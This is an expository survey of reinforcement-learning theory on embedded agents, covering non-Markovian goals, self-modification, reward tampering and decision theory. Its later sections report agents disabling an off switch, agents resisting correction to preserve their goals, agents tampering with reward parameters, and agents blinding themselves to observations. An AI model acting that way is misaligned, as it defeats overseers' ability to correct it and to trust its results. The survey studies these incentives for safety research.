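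In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks every policy correctly. They argue that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. This is a good reason for the standard, but its strictness makes impossibility results easier to prove. A designer who only needs the right policy to come out best can sometimes use a reward that doesn't meet it.

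They show that a single reward can replace several only when the goal ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of the rewards' expected totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising whichever objective is doing worst, meeting as many thresholds as possible, putting one objective strictly first, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

The last of these is common in engineering, but it can violate the axioms, as a slightly simplified example from Bowling and colleagues shows. A fast route earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, and a slow route earns 0 and scores +1. The goal is to maximise expected earnings while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. Tossing a fair coin between the routes gives an expected safety of 0, which is allowed, while always going fast is not, so the coin toss is better. Mixing each option equally with the slow route turns the coin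 toss into a 25% chance of going fast, which earns 0.25, and "always fast" into a 50% chance, which is now allowed and earns 0.5. "Always fast" is now the better option to mix in, and this reversal violates independence.

Risk causes a different problem. Many people would take a guaranteed reward of 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually describe this caution with a utility that grows more slowly as the total reward rises. Skalse and Abate ask whether a second reward could always add up to such a utility of the first reward's total. They prove that if two rewards have the same constant discount of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their totals differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, so the attitude to risk is the same. A second reward may still work in a particular environment. If the environment branches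 like a tree and the agent never returns to a state, each state reveals the whole past, so someone who knows the tree can build any transformation of the total into the reward.

The constant discount matters as well. Take an agent that doesn't discount, whose rewards $r$ are never negative and whose utility for a total $G$ is $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, a standard formula for caution. Then

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(r+G)} = (1 - e^{-\alpha r}) + e^{-\alpha r}\,(1 - e^{-\alpha G})$$

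This is a new reward plus a discounted utility, with a discount $e^{-\alpha r}$ that depends on the step, so it fits the theorem of Bowling and colleagues. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the certain 5 has a utility of 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, so the agent takes the certain 5 while using an ordinary Markov reward. Other standard utility formulas, such as the logarithm, don't split into these two parts. An agent that follows one of them has to remember how much it has already earned.

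Objectives can also conflict over time. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount of 0.5 because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. Adding up the two values gives:

| Plan | Value today |
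|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and puts work off again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preference must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, must be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and must rank tomorrow's actions today as it will rank them tomorrow. Under some technical conditions, no rule for combining objectives can guarantee all this if their discounts may differ, though a rule can if the discounts are equal. Pitis proposes a reward that depends on the past and needs one extra parameter per objective. In the example, the agent would have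 to remember that it has already had its day of play.

Some instructions concern what the agent could do, not just what it does. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires a way back, even if the agent never takes it. In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction only appears to depend on the environment. This limitation matters because reinforcement learning is meant for environments that the designer doesn't fully know.

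### Other ways to write down a goal

Adding memory to the reward is enough to handle the examples of the plant, the procrastinator and the agent with logarithmic utility. The simplest way is to let the reward depend on the full history, but this has the same drawbacks as using the history as the state. A *reward machine* is more compact. It has a finite number of modes, events move it from one mode to another, and the reward depends on the mode. For the plant, the machine needs one mode for "not yet watered" and another for "watered". The state of the environment and the mode of the machine together form the state of a new MDP, so the usual algorithms work again.

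Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare eleven such goal languages by what they can express and what computations they support. They describe reward machines as being as expressive as regular expressions, the patterns that a device with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. A reward machine cannot express "Water the plant as often as the neighbour has", because the count has no upper limit. A program that computes rewards can keep count, but planning with an arbitrary program may be much harder. They also cite work from 2025 that adds a running total to the state, which allows goals such as keeping the total within a given range.

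Adding memory cannot turn a limit on *expected* safety into a Markov reward, because the limit depends on everything that might happen and the agent can remember only what did. Constraints and strict priorities need their own algorithms, and most of the existing ones handle only one type of goal. According to Abel and Ho's comparison, constraints are still compatible with dynamic programming, but strict priorities are not. Giving up independence can also lead an agent to abandon its own plans. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot must go slowly or may choose its route. Before the toss, the robot plans to go fast if it may choose. If the toss lets it choose and it then recalculates from that point on, going fast is no longer allowed, so it abandons its plan.

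If we drop completeness, a goal can leave some options incomparable, an idea the economist Robert Aumann worked out in 1962. The agent then no longer has a single number to maximise, so it needs a further rule for choosing between options that its goal doesn't rank.

For an agent like AIXI, the natural generalisation is to replace the sum of rewards in its formula with a utility for the entire history of actions and observations:

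$$\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad u(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})$$

The alternating maxima and sums work as before, and planning takes little extra computation because AIXI already considers every history separately. Over a finite life, $u$ can express any goal that meets the first four conditions, but the designer has to specify it for every possible history. The function also depends only on what the agent does and observes, so it gives a living plant and a convincing picture of one the same value if they produce the same observations. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by letting the designer, who may observe more than the agent, compute the reward, but then the agent depends on the designer to keep sending it.

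These difficulties would arise even if the agent were separate from its world. Alexei is outside his video game, but he could still want to water a plant in it exactly once, and a reward based only on the time of day couldn't express that goal either. The problem is the limited language for expressing goals, which can be fixed with a larger state or a richer language. Even if Emmy adopted all these repairs, the world could still change her, perhaps including the part of her that receives the reward.

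## What if the environment can change the agent?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid of tiles that contains a gold coin and a flask of whisky. The agent moves one tile at a time, and each step gives a reward of -1. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5, but it also raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so from then on the agent moves at random 90% of the time. The rewards correctly represent the designers' goal, unlike many in the previous section. The best policy is to walk around the flask, but a Q-learning agent drinks the whisky.

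### Why Q-learning drinks the whisky

Suppose the coin is five steps away, the whisky is on the first tile of the path, and walking around it takes two extra steps. Avoiding the whisky earns a total reward of $50 - 7 = 43$. After drinking, only one move in ten is deliberate and the random moves roughly cancel out, so the agent advances about one tile every ten steps and needs about 40 steps for the last four tiles. Drinking therefore earns only about $5 + 50 - 41 = 14$.

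After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of action $a$ in state $s$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The maximum stands for the best action in the next state, which a drunk agent usually fails to take. Without discounting, Q-learning arrives at a value of $5 + 50 - 5 = 50$ for drinking and prefers it to 43. More experience doesn't help, because every update contains the same maximum. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action $a'$ that the agent really takes next and moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, so the drunken detours lower the value of drinking. When Leike and colleagues trained a deep-learning agent for a million steps with each rule, the Q-learning version drank and the Sarsa version did not. They also noticed that Q-learning quickly learns to avoid the whisky if each update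 adds up the rewards of three real steps before it takes the maximum.

They explained the difference by the fact that Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning is *off-policy* and learns about the best policy it could follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't quite right. They added one function to the MDP, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ occurs when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For a drunk agent with four moves, it is

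$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = 0.1\,\pi(a \mid s) + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4}$$

In an ordinary MDP, $P_A$ equals $\pi$. They then tested a variant of Sarsa whose updates use an action newly drawn from $\pi$ instead of the one that occurred. This variant is on-policy, but it drank the whisky like Q-learning. The behavior therefore depends on which action the update uses. They also proved that if Q-learning tries every action in every state infinitely often, it converges to the values for a world in which nothing modifies its actions.

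The whisky problem disappears if the agent records the action it chose instead of the one that occurred. "Go right" then often fails in the drunk state, and Q-learning can learn this because it is an ordinary fact about transition probabilities. So the example fits into an MDP if the modeller treats the whisky's effect on movement as part of the environment. This repair works only if the modification depends on the policy solely through the action it prescribes in the current state. It fails if, for example, a supervisor overrides the agent after inspecting its whole program.

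Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore what happens to it. In another of the gridworlds, one tile has a 50% chance of halting the agent for the rest of the episode, and the agent can disable this off switch by taking a longer route to press a button. The designers want it to leave the button alone. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the two algorithms that drank the whisky left the button alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which keeps the policies that earn the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

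### An agent made of replaceable parts

Whisky changes a single number inside the agent. In a master's thesis, *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021), the environment can change nearly everything about it. An agent in this model consists of

- a set of sensors, each of which turns the state, the rewards and the other agents into a perception;
- a set of actions;
- a *brain*, a function that takes the reward, the perceptions and the available actions and returns an action and a new brain.

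At each step, every agent perceives, acts and updates its brain. The transition function then takes the state, the list of agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. It can give an agent a camera, remove its legs, erase its memory or delete it. Because the model includes the agents' brains, nothing outside it chooses their actions, and the whole system is a Markov chain of the kind described earlier.

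Miles rebuilt the whisky world on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten randomly placed walls. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, then returns to the start. It no longer earns anything for the whisky, and the whisky's effect is permanent. The permanent effect makes the problem much harder for any trial-and-error learner, because it needs to repeat a mistake to learn from it and can make this one only once.

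His solution, *just-copy-it*, lets a copy of the agent make the mistake:

1. The agent learns by Q-learning, uses only actions that won't modify it, and records its average reward.
2. When it is next to a modification it hasn't tested, and at least 1,000 steps have passed since the last test, it creates a copy on that tile. The copy can't make further copies.
3. The agent stands still for 1,000 steps and records the copy's reward.
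4. It deletes the copy. If the copy earned more per step than the agent had, the agent takes the modification itself, and otherwise it avoids that modification for good.

Over runs of 20,000 steps, just-copy-it earned far more than plain Q-learning, which drank the whisky and stayed drunk. But in one run, the copy happened to do better drunk than the agent had done sober, so the agent drank too. Miles concedes that plain Q-learning had no way to avoid the whisky, so the comparison mainly shows that the copying test works.

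He then added two more substances. *Java* resets the exploration rate to 0.05, which makes the whisky's effect reversible. With Java available, Q-learning learned to drink it and avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt's theorem, under which Q-learning should have no reason to avoid a whisky that carries no penalty, doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent sees the full state. This agent sees only the four neighbouring tiles and can't tell whether it is drunk. *Soap* erases everything the agent has learned, including any record of what the soap did, so Q-learning couldn't learn to avoid it. Just-copy-it did learn to avoid it, since only the copy lost its memory. Its drawback is that it must stand still for 3,000 steps to test all three substances.

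The last test resembles a program on a computer. The agent moves through a list of files and sorts them. It earns one point for each line it puts in order and loses a tenth of a point for each swap. Three of the files are programs. One teaches the agent a more efficient sorting method, one removes its ability to sort, and one erases its memory. Over 500,000 steps, just-copy-it learned the better method and avoided the two harmful files. A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did reasonably well with the slower method. A Q-learning agent that could run them lost its ability to sort and earned nothing.

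The results are good for a simple idea, but the algorithm gets a lot of help. Its sensors detect which tiles will modify it, and it can make and delete copies at will. The 1,000-step test would miss a bomb that goes off after a million steps. The agent also rejected a camera that would have let it see several tiles in every direction, because the copy didn't have time to learn how to use so much information. Soap that erased the memory of every agent at once would defeat the method entirely.

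The model still treats sensors, actions and brains as indivisible. If a stone cracks a camera's lens, the transition function has to remove one sensor and add a worse one, which the brain treats as completely new. An agent can't build another agent out of parts unless the transition function contains a special rule for it. The reward also still reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the world can alter.

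### Choosing a program for the world to run

The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with *space-time embedded intelligence*, which gives up the fixed parts. AIXI's policy stays the same whatever happens in the environment. Orseau and Ring instead treat the agent as a program that the environment runs, and which the environment can therefore slow down, rewrite or destroy. Somebody, such as a designer, chooses the program at the start and has no further influence. In simplified notation, the best choice is

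$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \,:\, \ell(\pi) \le L} \; \sum_{h} \rho(h \mid \pi)\, u(h)$$

- $\pi$ is a program, $\ell(\pi)$ its length in bits, and $L$ the longest program that fits.
- $\rho(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability of the world history $h$ if the world starts out with $\pi$ in it.
- $u(h)$ is how much the designer values that history.

AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step. This formula has only one, over programs, and everything the program later does is part of $h$. If the program takes a long time to compute, the world changes in the meantime, so computation time now matters. If the whisky scrambles the program, $\rho$ includes the consequences. Suppose "walk straight to the coin" takes 10 bits and "walk around the flask" takes 12. A designer with room for 12 bits picks the second program, which is worth 43 in the earlier example. If there is room for only 10, the best available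 program is the first, which gets drunk and collects about 14.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the most extreme version, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. They accept that this version seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their objection is strong, because the formula defines the best program but we can't learn anything else about that program from it, such as whether it plans, explores or protects itself. For one $\rho$ the best program might be a careful planner, and for another it might be a few bits that trigger a useful chain reaction and then disappear. To derive anything about how agents behave, we need to put some structure back.

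### Would an agent change its own goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, keep the history-based loop and add one ability. Every action now has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will have at the next step. (Some policies are out of reach. Since actions now include choices of policy, there are always more policies than any set of actions can name.)

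Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}\Big]$$

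$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big]$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step $k$. "Same" means that the agent predicts its future actions as if its current policy would choose them all, and "changed" means that it predicts them from the policy it will have when it takes them.

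Suppose the discount is 0.9 and honest chess earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that has typed the command is indifferent between moves, so from the next step on it earns only 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Agent | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its new utility function will assign the maximum utility to every future. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident or for no reason. The realistic agent sees that its successor would play terrible chess, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that all three patterns hold in general. For the realistic agent, they show that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original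 utility function, at least in the situations that arise.

This makes precise the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals because a future self with other goals would be less likely to achieve them. It also shows that the argument holds only if the agent judges the future by its present goals and predicts how changing them would affect its behaviour. Agents designed on the assumption that the world can't affect them typically fail the second condition and are therefore ignorant. Q-learning in the whisky world makes the same error, because it values the future as if the agent would be sober when choosing its moves.

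The theorem assumes that a realistic agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do, whereas the whisky agent had to learn the effects of whisky by drinking it. A realistic agent also keeps pursuing its first utility function even if that function is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct it. If it is supposed to learn its goals gradually, it has a reason to stop learning and keep the ones it has. If its designers make it explore when exploring lowers its expected utility, it may remove the part of itself that explores.

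### Tampering with the reward function

In practice, the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and people often revise it as they notice mistakes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that can reach that program. In their gridworld, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

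$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function to give $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the function's parameters between $-1$ and $+1$.

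Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the wrong reward function gives $+1$ per rock and $-1$ per diamond. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plans well sets both parameters to $+1$ and pushes all three objects into the goal. It then receives 3 per step, whereas it would receive 2 if it left the function unchanged and delivered only the rocks.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal influence. Influencing something can help an agent get reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. Writing $\Theta_2$ for the reward function at step 2, the diagram for the ordinary agent contains two such chains:

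$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The user wants the agent to earn reward through the state $S_2$, by moving objects. The second chain allows it to earn reward by changing the reward function instead. If a diagram has no such chain, the agent has no incentive to change the function, but the presence of a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

They cut the second chain by having the agent at step $k$ judge the whole future by the function it has at step $k$, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber:

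$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

By the agent's current reward function, a future with all three objects in the goal is worth $2 - 1 = 1$ per step, and a future with only the rocks is worth 2, so flipping the tiles is now a bad plan. The agent may still benefit from controlling the reward function, because the function will determine what it does later. Its behaviour therefore depends on how it predicts its own future actions, as the chess player's did.

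If the agent takes into account that its goal may change, it predicts that walking past the user will make it collect diamonds. Its current function values that future at $-1$ per step, so it walks around the user and collects rocks, as a realistic agent would. If it plans as though it would always pursue its current goal, it expects to deliver the rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It takes the direct route, the user corrects the function, and the agent collects diamonds as intended.

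In this gridworld, as with the off switch, the less perceptive agent is clearly better, but it has drawbacks. It may spend some time pushing rocks into the goal and then have to take them out again. It also doesn't protect its reward function, so it could step on one of the special tiles by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidental changes or to let the user change it.

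Both versions also assume that nothing else in the world reacts to the reward function. If other agents can read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also depend only on the state of the world, so that it doesn't reward the agent for having a particular reward function in the future. Finally, an agent that foresees its own changes must be unable to learn about the world from the function. Otherwise, it might alter the function to see how the user reacts.

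Another approach is to give the agent a reason to want corrections. It can treat the user's actions as evidence about the reward function the user intends, and try to maximise that function. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user first and then collects diamonds. But it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn how the user's behaviour relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship in advance. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as noise. A variant avoids this by having the agent maximise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Both agents still have an incentive to find out what the user wants, which could include interrogating the user by force.

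### The delusion box

Even an unaltered reward function can give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. In another gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the agent has to water tomato plants that each have a 3% chance of drying out at every step. Its reward is the number of plants that look watered. If it steps onto a tile with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. The researchers trained two deep-learning algorithms in this world, and both learned to use the bucket and let the tomatoes dry out.

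In 2011, Ring and Orseau described the general problem using a *delusion box*, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. According to Leike and colleagues, Ring and Orseau showed that any reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to it. This is because the reward is part of what the agent receives, so an agent that controls everything it receives can give itself the highest possible reward forever.

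Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't help here, because that function never changes and it rates the view from inside the bucket as perfect. Similarly, the 2016 theorem about realistic agents shows that the chess player won't change its utility function, but it doesn't rule out the player altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the inputs as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

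One solution is to let the agent learn about the reward of a state without being in that state, for example from a person who can see the tomatoes. With several sources of information, the agent can notice that one of them disagrees with the rest. Another solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that it values watered plants and not the sight of them. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows that such an agent won't replace its goal with one that the bucket would satisfy, if it judges the change by its present goal and only modifies itself for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later proved that a realistic agent is safe even without the second condition.

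But the agent still has to learn the right model. Leike and colleagues ask how it could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. When the agent steps out of the bucket and sees dry plants, it could conclude either that the bucket was hiding them or that the bucket had watered them and stepping out dried them again. Both explanations can fit everything the agent has observed, and a goal about real tomatoes keeps it out of the bucket only if it accepts the first.

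## What if the environment responds to the agent's policy?

A self-driving car can change how other people drive just by having a reputation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, imagine a test of careful driving against aggressive driving. Each day the car picks a style at random, and other drivers don't know which. The careful days are slower but have fewer accidents, so careful driving wins. Suppose the manufacturer then makes every car careful. People learn that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut them off and refuse to give way. Journeys become much longer than in the test, and part of the safety benefit disappears. (Real drivers have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars.)

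The car may brake in exactly the same situation before and after the change, and yet different things happen next. The transition function of an MDP has no argument for the policy, but it is easy to add one:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) \quad\longrightarrow\quad P(s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

If other drivers know only what the car has done in the past, the extra argument is unnecessary, because the state can include the past. It becomes necessary when they learn the policy in some other way, such as from a review, from another car with the same software, or from the code itself, as the thief did with the robot's program.

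### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

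Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$, whatever the agent chooses. Given that the agent takes one box, the expected payout is $1{,}000{,}000\,p$. Given that it takes both, the expected payout is $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$. One box is better if

$$p > \frac{1{,}001{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.5005$$

so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, one box is worth \$900,000 and two boxes are worth \$101,000.

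But the million is already in the box or it isn't. If it is there with probability $q$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$, so taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $q$ is.

Each calculation follows from a general theory. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the action as evidence about hidden facts, and *causal decision theory* (CDT) does not. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the value of an action $a$ as

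$$\text{EDT:}\quad \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_e P(e \mid s, a)\, u(e)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \sum_s P(s) \sum_e P(e \mid s, a)\, u(e)$$

where $s$ is a hidden fact that the action can't influence, such as the contents of the box, $e$ is what the agent then receives, and $u(e)$ is its utility. The only difference is between $P(s \mid a)$ and $P(s)$. The standard theory of an agent outside its environment doesn't settle which to use. It starts from one set of outcome probabilities for each action, and a modeller could fill in either kind.

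EDT looks worse in another problem that they discuss. A parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Someone offers the agent a kitten. Petting it is enjoyable and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite. An agent following EDT therefore refuses, even though refusing wouldn't remove the parasite, while an agent following CDT pets the kitten. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already feels the attraction learns nothing more by acting on it. Everitt and colleagues think a decision theory should be judged by how much utility it obtains, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Philosophers also disagree. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

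### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* presents the causal theorist's reply using a variant in which an observer puts \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and usually gets \$1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets \$1,000. Blue is much richer but gives up \$1,000 every month, and Green couldn't have done better. Similarly, if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the feature the scan looks for, so their wealth reflects better opportunities rather than better decisions.

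This is a good reply to the argument from wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists may also hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even though the act of one-boxing isn't rational. The comparison with eye colour is weaker if the predictor reads the agent's program, because it then rewards the procedure that makes the decision. But that is mainly a reason for a designer to install a one-boxing program, and it doesn't show that leaving \$1,000 behind is rational once the boxes' contents are fixed.

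Wells also looks for a fairer contest, with the same opportunities for everyone. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a \$6,000 cheque or a \$4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay \$3,000 for it, which is never sensible. A predictor guesses whether the agent will pay, then sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay. It is off if the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. Otherwise the predictor sets it at random. The agent can look at the light for free, or pay \$2,000 to decide without seeing it.

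Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box is conclusive evidence that it contains the cheque, so an EDT agent expects a certain gain of \$3,000 from paying. Taking the box for free carries a one-third chance of the bill and an expected gain of \$2,667, so the agent pays. If the light is off, it also pays, because it expects to lose \$3,667 by paying and \$4,000 by taking the box for free. An EDT agent that foresees this gives up \$2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, and loses \$1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains \$1,000 on average. Unequal opportunities don't explain the difference, since the coin has the same odds for both agents.

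Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes but reject the usual argument for it. *Why Take Both Boxes?* gives counterexamples to the dominance principle behind the calculation with $q$, and argues instead from a principle based on maximising actual value.

### Several decisions in a row

Everitt and colleagues show that EDT can be extended to a sequence of actions in two ways. An *action-evidential* agent uses only its next action as evidence, and a *policy-evidential* agent uses its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one natural extension, because intervening on future actions gives the agent no evidence about hidden facts. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole plan therefore gives the same prediction for the next step as intervening on the next action alone.

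They programmed all three agents and compared them on variants of the two problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb, with a contract on offer | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look inside | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
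| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Kitten, with a doctor available | doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | doctor, pets |

The contract costs \$300,000 and imposes a \$2,000 fine if the agent takes both boxes. The causal agent signs it if the prediction hasn't happened yet, because signing can cause the predictor to fill the box. The evidential agents don't sign, because they would take one box anyway. However, they avoid looking inside the opaque box, because once they know its contents they would take both. Wells calculates that with a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential agent would pay up to \$799,000 not to look.

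The two evidential agents behave differently when a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the test. This is worse than the original mistake because the agent now decides not to seek treatment based on self-restraint that is only hypothetical.

The causal agent has a different weakness. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to the randomness of the environment without changing any probability that the agent could observe. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent may act differently. The researchers know of no general rule for deciding where the uncertainty belongs.

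### Twins and an absent-minded driver

A copy of the agent can replace the predictor. Suppose two identical programs sit in separate rooms, each with \$1,000 on the table. Each can take or leave its thousand, and receives \$1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves its thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking the thousand whatever the other does, but both do better if both leave it than if both take it. The payoffs are also the same as in Newcomb's problem. Programs that follow CDT take the thousand, since nothing that happens in one room affects the other, and end up with \$1,000 each. Programs that follow EDT leave it and get \$1,000,000 each.

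This is plausible for software. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that several AI agents may be instances of the same base model, and they define "embedded equilibria" for agents that take such similarities into account. The connection between the copies is logical, not causal, because two runs of the same program on the same input must give the same output. A diagram of causes and effects therefore doesn't easily capture it, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores it.

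The agent can even meet itself at different times. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver who passes two motorway exits on the way home. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. His policy therefore consists of a single number, the probability $x$ of continuing at an exit. Its value is

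$$4x(1-x) + x^2 = 4x - 3x^2$$

which is highest at $x = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the driver has to randomise, although every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't.

Policy-dependence appears here even without a predictor, as soon as we treat "at an exit" as the state. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of his visits to an exit are to the first one. Continuing therefore leads to another exit with probability 3/5. For a driver who continues with probability 1/3, that figure is 3/4. The transition probabilities for the same state and action thus depend on the policy. Adding the history to the state would fix this, but the driver has forgotten the history.

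### What choosing a policy offers

Before setting off, the driver compares complete policies and finds the best one. At an exit, he might start again. Suppose he has planned on 2/3, so he thinks it 60% likely that he is at the first exit, and suppose he assumes that any new probability $x$ would apply at both exits. The expected payoff from here is then

$$0.6\,(4x - 3x^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3x)$$

which is highest at $x = 1/3$. But a driver who does this at every exit earns only $4/3 - 1/3 = 1$ per trip. If he instead assumes that his choice affects only the present exit, leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Choosing the policy in advance gives 4/3 without any view about which exit he has reached.

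In an example from *Embedded Agency*, Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $b$ that it is high, and Alice loses $b^2$ dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses \$1 on high cards and 50 cents on average. Bob can work out what she would have done with the other card, so her loss depends on her policy and not just on what she does with the card in her hand.

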